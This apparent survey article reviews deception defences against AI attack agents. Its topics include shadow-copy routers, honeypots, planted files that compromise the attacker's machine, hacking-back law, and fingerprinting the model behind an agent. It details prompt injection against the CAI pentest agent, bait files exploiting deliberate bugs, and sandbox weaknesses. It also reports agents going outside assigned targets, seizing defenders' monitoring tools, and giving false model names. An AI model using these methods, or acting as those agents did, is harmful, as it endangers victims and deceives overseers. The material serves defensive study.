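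The defence mostly moved ARTEX's exploits to copies of the applications, where they did no harm. With the static plan, ARTEX broke into the copies of 22 of the 30 applications that it had compromised without a defence and attacked in a valid run. If the lures had mainly confused it, it should have produced far fewer working exploits on either version of the application. It may have failed on the other eight copies because the lures distracted it a little, or because agents don't succeed every time. The deception arms also nominally had 25% more time, although deliberate delays of a few seconds per false answer used up some of it.

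The defence therefore depends on confirming the attacker before it sends a working exploit. With the static plan, the router confirmed ARTEX after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on CVE-Bench, and five requests and 20 seconds on the new applications. In two runs, ARTEX sent several attacks to the real application before the router confirmed it, but none of them worked.

The analyst listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. Six of the 17 plans that missed it were for applications that ARTEX could compromise without a defence. The router still caught ARTEX each time, because it touched a lure or attacked another place on the list before it found the real flaw. In one of these runs, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to an address that didn't exist before it opened a decoy. An agent that went straight to an unlisted flaw would have reached the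 real application. The analyst may do worse on new vulnerabilities, since those in the tests were public and its model may have learned about them in training.

ARTEX also reported planted secrets to its operator as genuine. It made 30 such reports in 120 tasks, 20 of them without a working exploit. Five of the 30 called another item a decoy, which resembles the recognition–action gap. In one, ARTEX rejected a planted administrator password because the login failed, then reported a planted key from the same file as real. It seems to have doubted only the secrets it could test. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, although the researchers recorded its answers differently.

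In the 51 pairs of valid runs, the augmented version led to 17 false reports and the static plan led to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The augmented version added a little under $2 to the cost of each attack. The cheaper static plan provided most of the protection.

### Redirecting compared with blocking

Roh and colleagues did not test a router that refuses every request from a confirmed attacker. Such a router would probably have protected the real applications about as well, because the later requests wouldn't have reached them either. The best argument for a shadow copy is that a redirected attacker may carry on, reveal its methods and report false results, while a blocked attacker knows it has been blocked and can try again from elsewhere. The experiment shows that ARTEX carried on after it was redirected, but it doesn't show that this left the defender better off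 than blocking would have.

In *Stinging the Swarm*, Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026) placed a gate called Talos in front of a simulated industrial pump controller and attacked it with 2,400 agents. Talos refuses dangerous commands and moves agents it classifies as hostile to an imitation controller that accepts every command. No command took effect on the protected controller, even though Talos moved only about a quarter of the agents, so refusing commands must have provided most of the protection. The imitation mainly provided information. Of the 600 agents ordered to disclose nothing, 231 still filled in a fake diagnostic form there, with fields for their software and the settings they had changed.

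The Talos result is limited because all the agents ran on one model and were told to write the highest possible values, which a controller can easily reject as out of range. The controller's own check rejected all 1,427 commands that Talos let through. An attacker who chose harmful but plausible values would be a harder test.

Any router that treats clients differently also has to recognise them when they return. In the Gingerbread House tests, the attacker had its own private entry point, so the router could attribute every request made there to the attacker. A real router would have to rely on a network address or login session. If an attacker changed either one, the router would treat it as a normal client again, giving it another chance to reach the real application. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which agents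 changed addresses without an operator.

The tests also provide little evidence about legitimate users. The researchers sent a simple program through the links of each protected application, and the router never confirmed it as an attacker in 117 runs. But unlike real customers, the program didn't log in, search or upload anything. A company's own AI agents may be at greater risk than its customers, since the legitimate agent in *Optional Traps* used a decoy key even though it already had the right one.

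The router has no way to return a confirmed client to the real application, so a customer mistakenly sent to the shadow copy could place an order that the company never receives. Anagnostakis and colleagues avoided this problem by letting both versions of their server share data, which was safe because the system undid every attack it caught. The Gingerbread House lets attacks succeed on the copy, so it has to keep the data separate.

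## Tests that compromise the attacker's own machine, and the law on hacking back

An attacking agent has to bring material from its target onto its own machine. It downloads files, unpacks them and sometimes runs programs it finds, often on a system that also holds its operator's keys. A defender who controls the target can use this to run code on the attacker's machine. Mantis did this in 2024 with planted instructions. Researchers have since done it with planted files, which worked on almost every attack agent they tried. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a private company that did the same to a real intruder would probably break the law.

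### A web page that hijacked a security tester's agent

CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is a penetration-testing framework from Alias Robotics. Per Mannermaa Rynning of Oracle discovered that a hostile web server could take control of it, and reported the flaw to the developers. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) describes the attack and the fixes.

The agent requested basic information from the server and got an ordinary answer. It then fetched a page containing a note that looked like a system message. The note described a supposed security flaw in the page and included a disguised command for testing it. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, worked out what the command was and prepared to run it. The researchers stopped the agent before it ran the command, which would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine. In another version, the agent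 sent the server a list of its own settings, including an API key.

CAI already put labels around web content, with an instruction to treat it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the model treated the labels as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

They tried each of the 14 versions of the attack ten times, and 128 of the 140 attempts worked, usually within about 20 seconds. The least effective version, which hid the instructions in comments, worked seven times out of ten.

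The fix has four layers. CAI can run its commands inside a container, and it checks web pages for known signs of prompt injection before the model reads them. It also refuses to write scripts that unpack and run hidden commands, and it screens the model's input and output using both fixed patterns and AI. With these protections on, none of the 140 attempts worked, and the average delay was about 12 milliseconds.

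The researchers used the same 14 versions before and after the repair, so the result gives little evidence about attacks the developers had not seen. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it against a known trick, and a new adversary still beat it. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the protection fragile, because any new ability in the model may open a way around it.

### Files that pass inspection

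By 2026, leading models usually recognised planted instructions, so Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues used none in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026). They call their method agent-phishing, after phishing emails, which trick people into opening harmful attachments.

One of their honeypots offered encrypted password files next to the only program that could open them. To get the passwords, an agent had to download and run the program. Leading models inspect such a program first, so the researchers put no openly hostile code in it. The program did its stated job but contained a bug of the kind honest developers make, and the researchers had built one of the data files to exploit it. The agent found nothing malicious in the program and used it to open the file, which gave the researchers control.

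They tested three baits of this kind on ten attack frameworks, each running on six models, for 180 runs in total. The planted code ran in all 176 runs where the agent began the penetration test. In the other four, the model refused to start. The models had been told, through the harnesses, that they were working in an untrusted environment.

The researchers got these numbers from copies of the frameworks that they rebuilt inside a shared test system, although they also checked the attacks by hand. Each target was a honeypot built around the bait, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would choose the bait on a network full of real services.

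Pasquini and colleagues also examined 12 frameworks to see what an intruder could reach after getting in. In 11, the intruder could obtain keys or other secrets. Ten had either no sandbox or one the intruder could escape, and in at least eight the intruder could run code on the operator's own machine. CAI was among those eight, even though the researchers assumed its optional protections were switched on.

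The containers were weak partly because some attack tools, such as network scanners, need special privileges. Developers often granted those privileges to the whole container, and sometimes granted far more than the tools required. Seven frameworks had rules to restrain the agent, such as a ban on visiting government websites. The rules applied only to commands from the model, so anyone who had taken over the machine could ignore them.

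Strix did best, with no reliable route to its keys or the operator's machine. AgentTrap also failed to capture a key from Strix, because the harness keeps its tools separate from its keys.

The researchers used these methods to build BlackSea, a free deception tool for defenders. It plants files on a honeypot and collects information from the attacker's machine when an agent runs one of them. That information could be valuable because an agent's records may contain its instructions, stolen passwords and findings about other victims whom the defender could warn.

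The evidence for BlackSea comes from the laboratory tests, which measured whether agents ran the bait but not how much a defender would learn from a real intruder. The researchers work for Cracken, a company that sells AI-based security testing.

### ArtexPot

NebuSec tried a similar approach on ARTEX itself. NebuSec's ArtexPot is a set of honeypots that imitate company systems, code repositories and settings files. According to @IT, NebuSec ran ARTEX 36 times against six of these honeypots, using a DeepSeek model for half the runs and GPT-5.6 for the other half.

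Some of the honeypots exploited tools that the agent used. NebuSec found a previously unknown flaw in a program for recovering exposed source code, and reported it to the maintainer on the day it published its results. Other honeypots relied on steps that seem harmless, such as loading a backup in a format that can run code when a program reads it. The rest exploited the recognition–action gap by offering working credentials to get the agent to run code from the target.

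After getting a first foothold, NebuSec sent four more test programs, one of them written after the run had started, and counted the run as a success only if all four worked. By that measure, it gained full control of ARTEX's container in 33 of 36 runs, once in 27 seconds. It succeeded in all 18 runs with DeepSeek and 15 of 18 with GPT-5.6. The difference may be chance, because if the two models were equally vulnerable, all three failures would still fall on the same model about 23% of the time.

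Direct prompt injection failed in all eight attempts. Command injection, which uses text written so that ordinary software treats part of it as a command, failed in all 17. Eight attempts are too few to show that prompt injection never works on ARTEX, because a method that worked a third of the time would still fail eight times in a row about 4% of the time. But zero successes in eight attempts is far below the 91% success rate against CAI a year earlier.

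These attacks were easier because ARTEX used a single container with full privileges and its workers could not warn each other. According to @IT, ARTEX also did too little to warn its agents about files taken from a target. When one worker loaded a file that another had marked as dangerous, it may never have seen the warning, and ARTEX did not turn the warning into an order to stop.

NebuSec later added a seventh honeypot, a fake software kit for signing requests to a company's internal service. In the first four runs, the kit contained hidden hostile code. For the next four, NebuSec removed that code and relied on a deliberate flaw, much as Pasquini and colleagues had. NebuSec's code ran within three minutes in all eight runs, and no agent noticed during the six to ten minutes that NebuSec watched. Checking files more carefully may therefore give an attacker little protection, since a program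 with an ordinary-looking flaw can pass inspection.

The live evidence is much more limited. NebuSec put ArtexPot on its public website on November 15, 2026, and on November 30 it recorded visits from ARTEX and from a framework it could not name. It confirmed five sessions in which NebuSec got a command line on a visitor's system, two from ARTEX and three from the other framework. Unlike the laboratory sessions, these had only an ordinary user's privileges. NebuSec could not confirm what had made the visitors' software run the code, or that any session had reached the machine outside the container.

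The visits came two days after NebuSec published its findings, so some of the visitors may have been researchers trying out the honeypots. The five sessions show that the method can work outside the laboratory, but not how often, because there is no count of the agents that visited and left unharmed.

### Designing for an agent that will be fooled

NebuSec and Pasquini et al. both assume that an agent will eventually run something hostile, and they recommend fixes meant to limit the damage. CAI's fix relies mostly on catching hostile material before the agent runs it.

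Pasquini and colleagues propose a design in which a worker handles the target's files in a disposable container that holds no keys. A separate component keeps the keys, issues commands, and treats everything the worker sends back as potentially hostile. Tools that need special privileges run in separate containers and accept only a few kinds of request. All traffic leaves through a filter that the worker can't change. NebuSec adds that a warning from one worker should be able to stop the others. Pasquini and colleagues base their case for the design on weaknesses they found in existing frameworks, and did not test a finished version of their own.

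An attacker who adopted the design would greatly limit what a counterattack could achieve. The defender might still get code to run, and could probably communicate with it, because the filter has to let the agent reach its target. But the code would run in a nearly empty container that the attacker would soon delete.

### Decoys, stolen files and access

A defender can study an intruder without accessing the intruder's machine, for example by running a fake login page on the defender's own system and recording what visitors do there. This is usually the safest approach under computer-crime law, although privacy law may limit what the defender can record and keep.

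Files that an intruder takes are harder to classify. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (Weinberg, 2025) uses the term "passive hack-back" for traps hidden in stolen or leaked material, including honeytokens, tracking beacons and payloads designed for a particular environment. In each case, the defender waits for the attacker to do something with the material.

The legal risks of these traps differ widely. A stolen honeytoken does nothing until someone tries it on a service that the defender monitors. A beacon is content in a file that contacts the defender when someone opens the file, which may reveal the computer's network address. A payload can run the defender's code on that computer. The computer's owner has not agreed to any of this, and it makes little difference to them that the defender waited for the attacker to open the file.

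AgentTrap's key capture is another borderline case. The agent itself sends the key, and none of the defender's code runs on the agent's machine, but using the key afterwards would mean entering somebody else's account.

BlackSea, ArtexPot and Mantis's counterattack mode all run code on the attacker's side, so they come closest to the ordinary meaning of hacking back. In *Say Shibboleth*, Dario Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as BlackSea and Mantis's counterattack can count as hacking back, and conclude that defenders cannot use them generally. Pasquini helped to develop both methods.

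### The law in the United States and the United Kingdom

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also prohibits knowingly sending a program or command to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. In practice, the Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet. It exempts authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but has no exemption for the victim of an attack.

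In guidance revised in 2018, the US Department of Justice tells victims of cyber incidents not to access or damage a system that appears to be involved in an attack. The department warns that doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive, and that the system may belong to another victim.

The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, would have protected victims who used beacons to identify an intruder. It would also have allowed some victims to enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes after notifying the FBI. Neither version became law. The sponsors evidently thought that even beacons needed legal protection, though the bill treated them more leniently than direct access.

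In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. It also prohibits unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer. The Act preserves certain powers of the police and other authorities but, like the American statute, has long had no general exception for a company under attack. Legislators often propose changes to both laws, so a company would need to check the current text before relying on either.

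In 2025, Japan passed a law that allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces to access and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks. The law doesn't give private companies that power.

A defender has only a weak argument that access was authorised because the agent chose to download and run the file. Criminals also rely on people choosing to open attachments, and nobody takes that as permission to control the victim's computer. The agent's operator has agreed to let it run tools, but not to let its target take over the machine. Replacing the hostile code with a deliberate flaw probably doesn't help either, since the defender still intends to gain access.

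### Whose machine is it?

The moral argument for hacking back usually starts from self-defence: if a person may use reasonable force to stop a burglar, a company should be able to disable a machine that is attacking it. The argument has some appeal when an attack moves faster than the police can respond. It holds only if the company knows whose machine it is striking and has no milder way to stop the attack.

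Attackers often use machines that belong to someone else, and even the machine that runs the model may belong to another victim. SiliconANGLE describes a campaign, investigated by Google's security company Mandiant, in which the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled an AI attack framework. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses. Google's analysts also saw suspected activity by another group that ran open-weight models inside hacked cloud accounts, which kept its prompts away from companies that monitor commercial AI services.

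A planted file is more precise than a counterattack on the address the traffic came from. If the agent runs on the attacker's own server and only routes its traffic through a victim's machine, the file will run on the attacker's server, while a counterattack would hit the victim. But if the agent runs on a hijacked server, the file will run on that victim's server. The defender may have to search the server to find out whose it is, even though the search itself is what needs to be justified.

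There are no good figures for how often this happens. Many attackers rent their own servers, and some of the 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles that Censys found were probably on rented machines. An automatic trap can't distinguish a rented server from a hospital's server before it runs.

The agent may also belong to someone who meant no harm. Help Net Security reports that the researcher whose ARTEX agent broke into WorkOS was running benchmark tests when it escaped. WorkOS called the contact unintended, and the researcher confirmed deleting the customer data. Such accidents may not be rare. In six of NebuSec's 36 main runs, ARTEX went outside its assigned target. Across these runs, its workers explored ARTEX's own network, tried to log in to its database and contacted real websites and cloud services. A counterattack on such an agent would hit a researcher who might have stopped it if someone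 had called.

Stolen keys, such as those that funded the campaign Amazon recorded, cause a similar problem. A defender who used a captured key would be spending another victim's money. Reporting the key to the provider would stop the attacker from using it and warn the owner.

The self-defence argument is also weaker when the trap is in a honeypot, because an agent opening a planted file there is not, at that moment, harming anything of value. The defender already knows it is hostile or out of control, and can block it, cancel any credentials it has used or send it to a shadow copy. A counterattack would be easier to justify if the same attacker were damaging a real system elsewhere. It may be, but activity in the honeypot alone doesn't show this.

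A defender's access can also outlast the attack. In ten of the 12 frameworks that Pasquini and colleagues examined, an intruder could keep control from one operation to the next. A defender who stayed that long would be spying on the machine's owner after the attack had ended, and might collect passwords and personal data stolen from other people. Those records could help identify the attacker and warn other victims, but police with legal authority can also look for them, and a court can limit what the police do.

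## Identifying the model and software behind an attack

Fingerprinting lets a defender learn something about an attacker without entering the attacker's machine. In tests published in November 2026, it identified the correct model out of 15 in about nine out of ten attacks, mainly because agents gave their model's name when a fake service required one. When it relied only on how the agents wrote, it was correct about half the time.

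### What a fingerprint offers

Knowing which model an attacker uses helps a defender choose a defence. Tracebit's context bombs need different texts for Western and Chinese models, and AgentTrap's request for an API key fooled some agents running on DeepSeek but none running on Claude. The harness also matters, since Strix kept its API key out of reach whether or not the request fooled its model.

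A fingerprint can also link attacks. Two break-ins by the same rare model in the same rare harness may well have the same operator. A match is much weaker evidence if the model is a cheap DeepSeek and the harness is ARTEX, because many unrelated attackers use both. Shared instructions would be a stronger link. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to tell whether two chat agents run on the same hidden instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.77 with a single pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. But it requires conversations with the agents, and defenders rarely get to converse with a network intruder.

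Over many attacks, fingerprints could show which models attackers prefer and how quickly they switch. They identify the software behind an attack but not the people. Investigators often attribute an intrusion to a known group by its techniques, but an agent can copy those techniques. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five Russian, Chinese and North Korean state hacking groups, using public descriptions of their methods. The agents broke into a simulated company network in all ten attempts. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appear in the official profile of the group they imitated.

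That measures overlap with a published profile, not whether an experienced analyst would be fooled. In eight of the ten attacks, the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control the network, a shared habit that came from none of the profiles. Correctly fingerprinting these attacks would identify Claude Opus 4.6 but give no information about who was running it.

### Questioning a model and watching it

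A model is much easier to identify if it answers questions. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy by sending an application as few as eight questions. Asking for the model's name was not enough, because most models could not give their own names and some gave another model's. For example, openchat_3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included text from OpenAI's models. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

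LLMmap asks a model about its origins and sends it prompts that bring out differences in behaviour between models. These include sentences that mix languages and harmful requests, which models refuse in characteristic words. A small neural network converts the answers into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known models.

Other methods give the agent tasks and examine how it handles them. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents three pairs of programming tasks. They identified the model from how it checked its work, recovered from errors and dealt with a test that contradicted its instructions. With 24 candidate models, they were right 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness, but each harness needed its own reference data. When they added models that were missing from the reference data, balanced accuracy was about 80%.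 *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a method that makes an agent copy awkward strings into a tool and examines how it repairs the resulting errors. The models in its tests were told to claim to be GPT-4o.

A defender under attack can't set the intruder's tasks or read its replies, but can still learn a lot from passive observation. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and timing of browsing agents on Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained a classifier to identify the model behind each agent. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong identifications. With all 14 models in the same harness, the score was 96% for the easiest model to recognise and 45% for the hardest. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another, but training on both brought the average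 score to between 74% and 81%. Random delays between actions made the classifier less reliable until the researchers retrained it on delayed visits.

The classifier had more trouble with models that were not in its training data. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when the training data included it, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks.

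In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) distinguished seven browsing agents from people and from each other by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. They compared complete products, so their results don't separate the model's influence from the harness's.

Both studies observed agents doing ordinary browsing on pages that recorded every click. An attacking agent often sends its requests from a command line, so it produces no mouse movements to record. The defender may also first have to establish that the visitor is an AI agent. A public honeypot run by Palisade Research used response times to do this.

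### Making the agent supply the evidence

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues deal with this by controlling what an intruder has to provide. The gate they compared with prompt injection asks for the model's name, but there are other kinds. A trap can put several gates in a row, each requiring some information or action before the visitor gets the keys. The title comes from a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of "shibboleth" revealed which side they were on.

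Some gates reveal more than others. Almost every visitor requests a home page in the same way, while a form with a free-text box can attract very different answers. To measure the difference, the researchers use total variation distance, which compares how often two attackers give each possible answer. If the frequencies are P(x) for one attacker and Q(x) for the other, the distance is:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

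The distance is 0 if the two attackers answer with the same frequencies and 1 if they have no answers in common. A gate's discriminative power, written δ, is the average distance over all pairs of different attackers, where an attacker is a particular model in a particular harness.

Take a gate with three possible answers. One model gives them with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another with frequencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The distance between them is:

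½ · (0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6

If the two models are equally likely, the best strategy is to guess the first model after the first answer, either model after the second, and the second model after the third. This is right (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the time, and no method can do better from one observation. Three independent answers raise the limit to about 91%, so putting several gates in a row helps. The real gain is probably smaller, because answers from a single attack are not independent. A gate could also do well on average, by separating most pairs of models perfectly, and still fail to distinguish two versions of the same model.

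### Names, writing and software habits

When a gate requires the model's name, agents often try false ones first. In one attack, Grok 4.6 made 123 connection attempts under 69 different names and used its own only once. The most common false names belonged to retired models, which probably appear often in training data. Thirteen of the 15 models tested gave the name of a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once.

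Pasquini and colleagues therefore keep a list of retired models and obvious placeholders, and accept the first properly formed model name that is not on it. This rule was right in 89% of runs, whereas taking the first name an agent gave would have been right in 76%.

Another kind of gate requires prose. Before it releases a key, a trap might demand a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. It rejects text that is too short. A classifier splits each text x into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to the less common ones, which turns the text into a long list of numbers, φ(x). The average of these lists is the attack's fingerprint, f. For each known model m, the researchers store a template T_m, the average fingerprint from test attacks with that model. They subtract the overall average μ from both and choose the model whose template points in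 the most similar direction:

best match = the model m with the largest cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

Adding a new model to the collection takes only a few test attacks. The researchers also tried more complicated classifiers, which were no better on familiar models and worse on new ones.

The harness affects the agent's prose much less than the model does, so a separate trap tests how the harness handles commands. The trap imitates a control system for a group of servers, and its log contains three credentials that look stolen. Some harnesses hide parts of apparent secrets before the model reads them, and they differ in what they hide. The trap records which credential the agent tries to use and whether that credential is complete.

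The trap also delays its reply to one request for a couple of minutes. Some harnesses stop the command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model do something else. Later, the agent has several servers to check. If its requests overlap, the harness probably runs tool calls in parallel, but if the agent sends each request only after the previous answer arrives, the harness probably runs them one at a time.

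The researchers read the source code of about 20 harnesses to learn their default settings, then rule out every harness that does not fit an observation. They treat some observations as weaker evidence because the model could have produced the same effect itself, for example by setting its own time limit.

### How often the traps were right

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models in three popular general-purpose harnesses, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Each attack had one of seven goals, such as collecting credentials or getting in unnoticed. Two of the traps prompted the agent for both a name and prose. One imitated a tool server, and the other a desk that approves changes to a company's systems.

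| Evidence used to name the model | Tool server | Change desk |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% |
| Writing | 45% | 54% |
| Declared name, or writing if there was no valid name | 91% | 92% |
| Writing, with a goal missing from the reference data | 36% | 54% |
| Writing, with a harness missing from the reference data | 41% | 51% |

A random guess would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing does help identify the model. But it improved accuracy by only two or three percentage points when added to the declared name. Across the two traps, writing alone identified Grok 4.6 in 81% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 21%. The combined method was still 90% to 92% accurate with unfamiliar goals and harnesses, mainly because a declared name needs no reference data. A fake remote-login server that collected names but no prose identified the model in 84% of runs.

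The control-system trap identified the correct harness in 92% of runs. Three of its six failures came from sessions too short to give useful evidence. There were only four candidate harnesses, and none was ARTEX or another framework built for attacks. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its 96% result may partly reflect the model. Attackers can also change a harness's default settings.

Even an accurate method can often be wrong when it names a rare model. Suppose a model is behind 1% of attacks, and the method recognises it in 90% of those attacks but also wrongly names it in 1% of other attacks. Fewer than half of the attacks attributed to that model would really involve it. Counts of attacks by common models would be much more reliable.

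In a small trial on the open internet, a trap identified one attacker as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The laboratory tests had included neither the model nor the harness. A name declared by the attacker is valuable in such cases because a classifier can't identify a model it has no reference texts for. But the target's records alone can't confirm that the declared name is true.

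### Why Trace's 98% is not a better score

Trace, another 2026 system, built by Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay, appears at first to do better. It is meant to identify the model behind a penetration-testing agent from the commands the agent types on a honeypot. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it named the correct model family in 98% of sessions.

Trace had an easier task than Shibboleth. It chose among seven families, each represented by one model, and every session took place in the same practice scenario. The Shibboleth tests had 15 candidates, including close relatives such as GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash, and varied the goal and the harness. Trace was trained and tested on the same kind of sessions, so the 98% doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar harness or goal.

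However, Trace does not rely on the agent to give its name, so its results are most comparable to the 45% to 54% for writing alone in the Shibboleth tests, not the 90% to 92% for the combined method. Commands may well identify models better than prose does, but only a test of both on the same attacks could settle that. The two methods also suit different stages of an attack, since Trace needs an agent that already has a command line on the honeypot. Trace does not try to identify the harness.

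### When the agent lies about its name

An attacker who knows about these traps can tell the agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the change desk with six models, using the names of three other real models. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method's accuracy also fell to 8% because it accepted any valid name. The accuracy of identifying models from their writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

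These two figures are much higher than the 54% for writing in the main test because the conditions were easier. Every agent had the same goal, each model ran in only one harness, and the reference texts covered all the models, harnesses and goals involved. The single goal and fixed harnesses probably mattered more than the full reference data or the choice of models. The 54% came from a test with equally full reference data, and in the main test writing alone identified these six models in an average of 53% of runs, compared with 49% for all 15. The agents weren't told to disguise their style, so the test shows only that lying about a name leaves the writing largely unchanged.

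The researchers suggest trusting the model name an agent declares only if the defender has reference texts for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from the agent's writing. This rule was 79% accurate when the agents lied and 100% accurate when they did not. It worked partly because none of the three false names was in the reference collection. A defender using it would accept a false name that was in the collection, unless they also checked that the writing matched the name.

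### Designing traps automatically

AI agents designed or refined all of these traps in a repeating process. Claude Opus 5 builds a trap and then looks for anything unrealistic in its own design. Five of the 15 models, chosen because they were the hardest to identify, attack the trap three times each. A judge agent studies some of the attack records with the models' names attached, then tries to name the models behind the rest. The researchers use its success to estimate δ, which they can't calculate directly because they don't know the true answer frequencies.

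The process also includes an interview with each attacking agent. The agent keeps its full record of the attack and receives questions that appear to come from its operator about whether the target seemed to be a honeypot and why the agent acted as it did. Another agent uses the interviews and the judge's results to revise the trap and saves general lessons for later designs.

Interviewing an agent can show which detail made it suspicious, but the explanation it gives afterwards may not be the real reason for its decision. When interviewed after the comparison with prompt injection, two of nine agents cited the gate as a reason for suspicion, although none had done so during the attack. The question may have prompted that answer.

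Pasquini and colleagues consider the process critical to getting records that are easy to tell apart. But the five models used to refine each trap came from the same group of 15 as the models in the final tests, so accuracy may be lower on models released later. The Go adversaries had a similar problem with unfamiliar programs. Repeating the process for each new generation of models should help, and would also replace traps that attackers have learned about from publications.

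## Evidence from honeypots and exposed attack servers

Researchers use honeypots on the open internet, and servers that attackers have left unprotected, to find out which agents criminals actually run, what the criminals want, and how often a person steps in to help. Laboratory tests only show how an agent behaves when a researcher has chosen the model, the goal and the target.

Honeypots mostly catch agents that probe everything they can reach, and exposed attack servers belong to people who made a mistake, so both sources give a skewed sample of attackers. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, and Google's analysts say the same of current frameworks in general in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. ARTEX's default settings partly explain the noise, but investigators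 would get the same impression if they were missing quieter agents.

Agents can also learn to avoid honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues report that Rouxii identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for and 19% when it didn't. If attackers adopt such prompts, honeypots may record fewer agents even as attacks increase.

### Finding agents among millions of visitors

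In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research describe an early attempt to find AI agents among ordinary attackers. They put a fake remote-login server on the internet and made it easy to break into. They planted prompts in the server's replies, asking visitors who got in to do something that an ordinary attack would not involve.

A script normally ignores such a request and continues with its list of commands, while a person or a language model can interpret the request and respond. The researchers then separated people from models by response time, because a model usually answers faster than a person can read a question and type a reply.

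In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. By June 2026, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen visitors had responded to a planted prompt. Three of them had also passed the timing test, so Palisade counts them as confirmed AI agents.

The test can confirm that a visitor was an AI agent, but not that it belonged to a criminal. The three confirmed agents used IP addresses in Hong Kong, Singapore and Poland, and the security company Dropzone AI suggests they may have been research experiments.

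Three in 16.6 million interactions is about one in 5.5 million, but that isn't the share of attackers who used AI, because one attacker can produce thousands of interactions and many never get far enough to see a planted prompt. The server also misses any agent that ignores the prompt. Newer models usually recognise planted instructions, but even a false reply would show that the visitor had read the prompt.

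### Why most alarms can be false

When agents are very rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten million visitors include ten AI agents. A planted question catches nine of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other visitors, which adds about 100 false alarms. The chance that a flagged visitor is really an agent is then:

9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If all 100 false alarms came from curious people, and a timing test removed 99 of them while keeping the nine agents, nine of the ten remaining alarms would be genuine. If the false alarms came from scripts that happened to repeat text from the server, the timing test would remove none of them, because scripts are fast too, and the chance that an alarm is genuine would stay at 8%.

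One false alarm per 1.2 million interactions would be enough to account for all 14 of Palisade's potential agents. A script is unlikely to give the right response by accident, so at least some of the 14 were probably agents. But checking an error rate that low would require millions of visits from attackers known not to use AI.

False alarms are a larger problem for Amazon's MadPot network, which records nearly two billion malicious interactions a day, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). A test that wrongly flagged one interaction in a million would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day.

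Analysts can reduce the uncertainty by studying a single session closely, as AWS did with the visitor that performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Computertrends reports that the visitor used the correct tool to steal fake credentials 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions, and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It also reports that about a quarter of the visitor's actions came less than half a second after the previous one, and that its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy.

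This timing is good evidence that no person typed the commands one by one. But someone could have watched the attack and suggested a new approach during one of the pauses. A model might also need that long to work out a new plan, and the activity seen from the decoy would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a defender would need the messages between the operator and the agent.

### Agents that hand over their plans

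Attackers sometimes send their agents' requests to a model on a defender's server by mistake. Each request contains the agent's goal, instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results. Encryption protects this material only on its way to the server. The model needs readable text, so the server's owner can read it too.

Attackers who use someone else's model without permission, a practice known as LLMjacking, save money and avoid the account bans that a commercial provider might impose. But they also reveal the plan of the attack to whoever runs the model. A defender can therefore collect plans by offering a fake model, without touching the attacker's machine.

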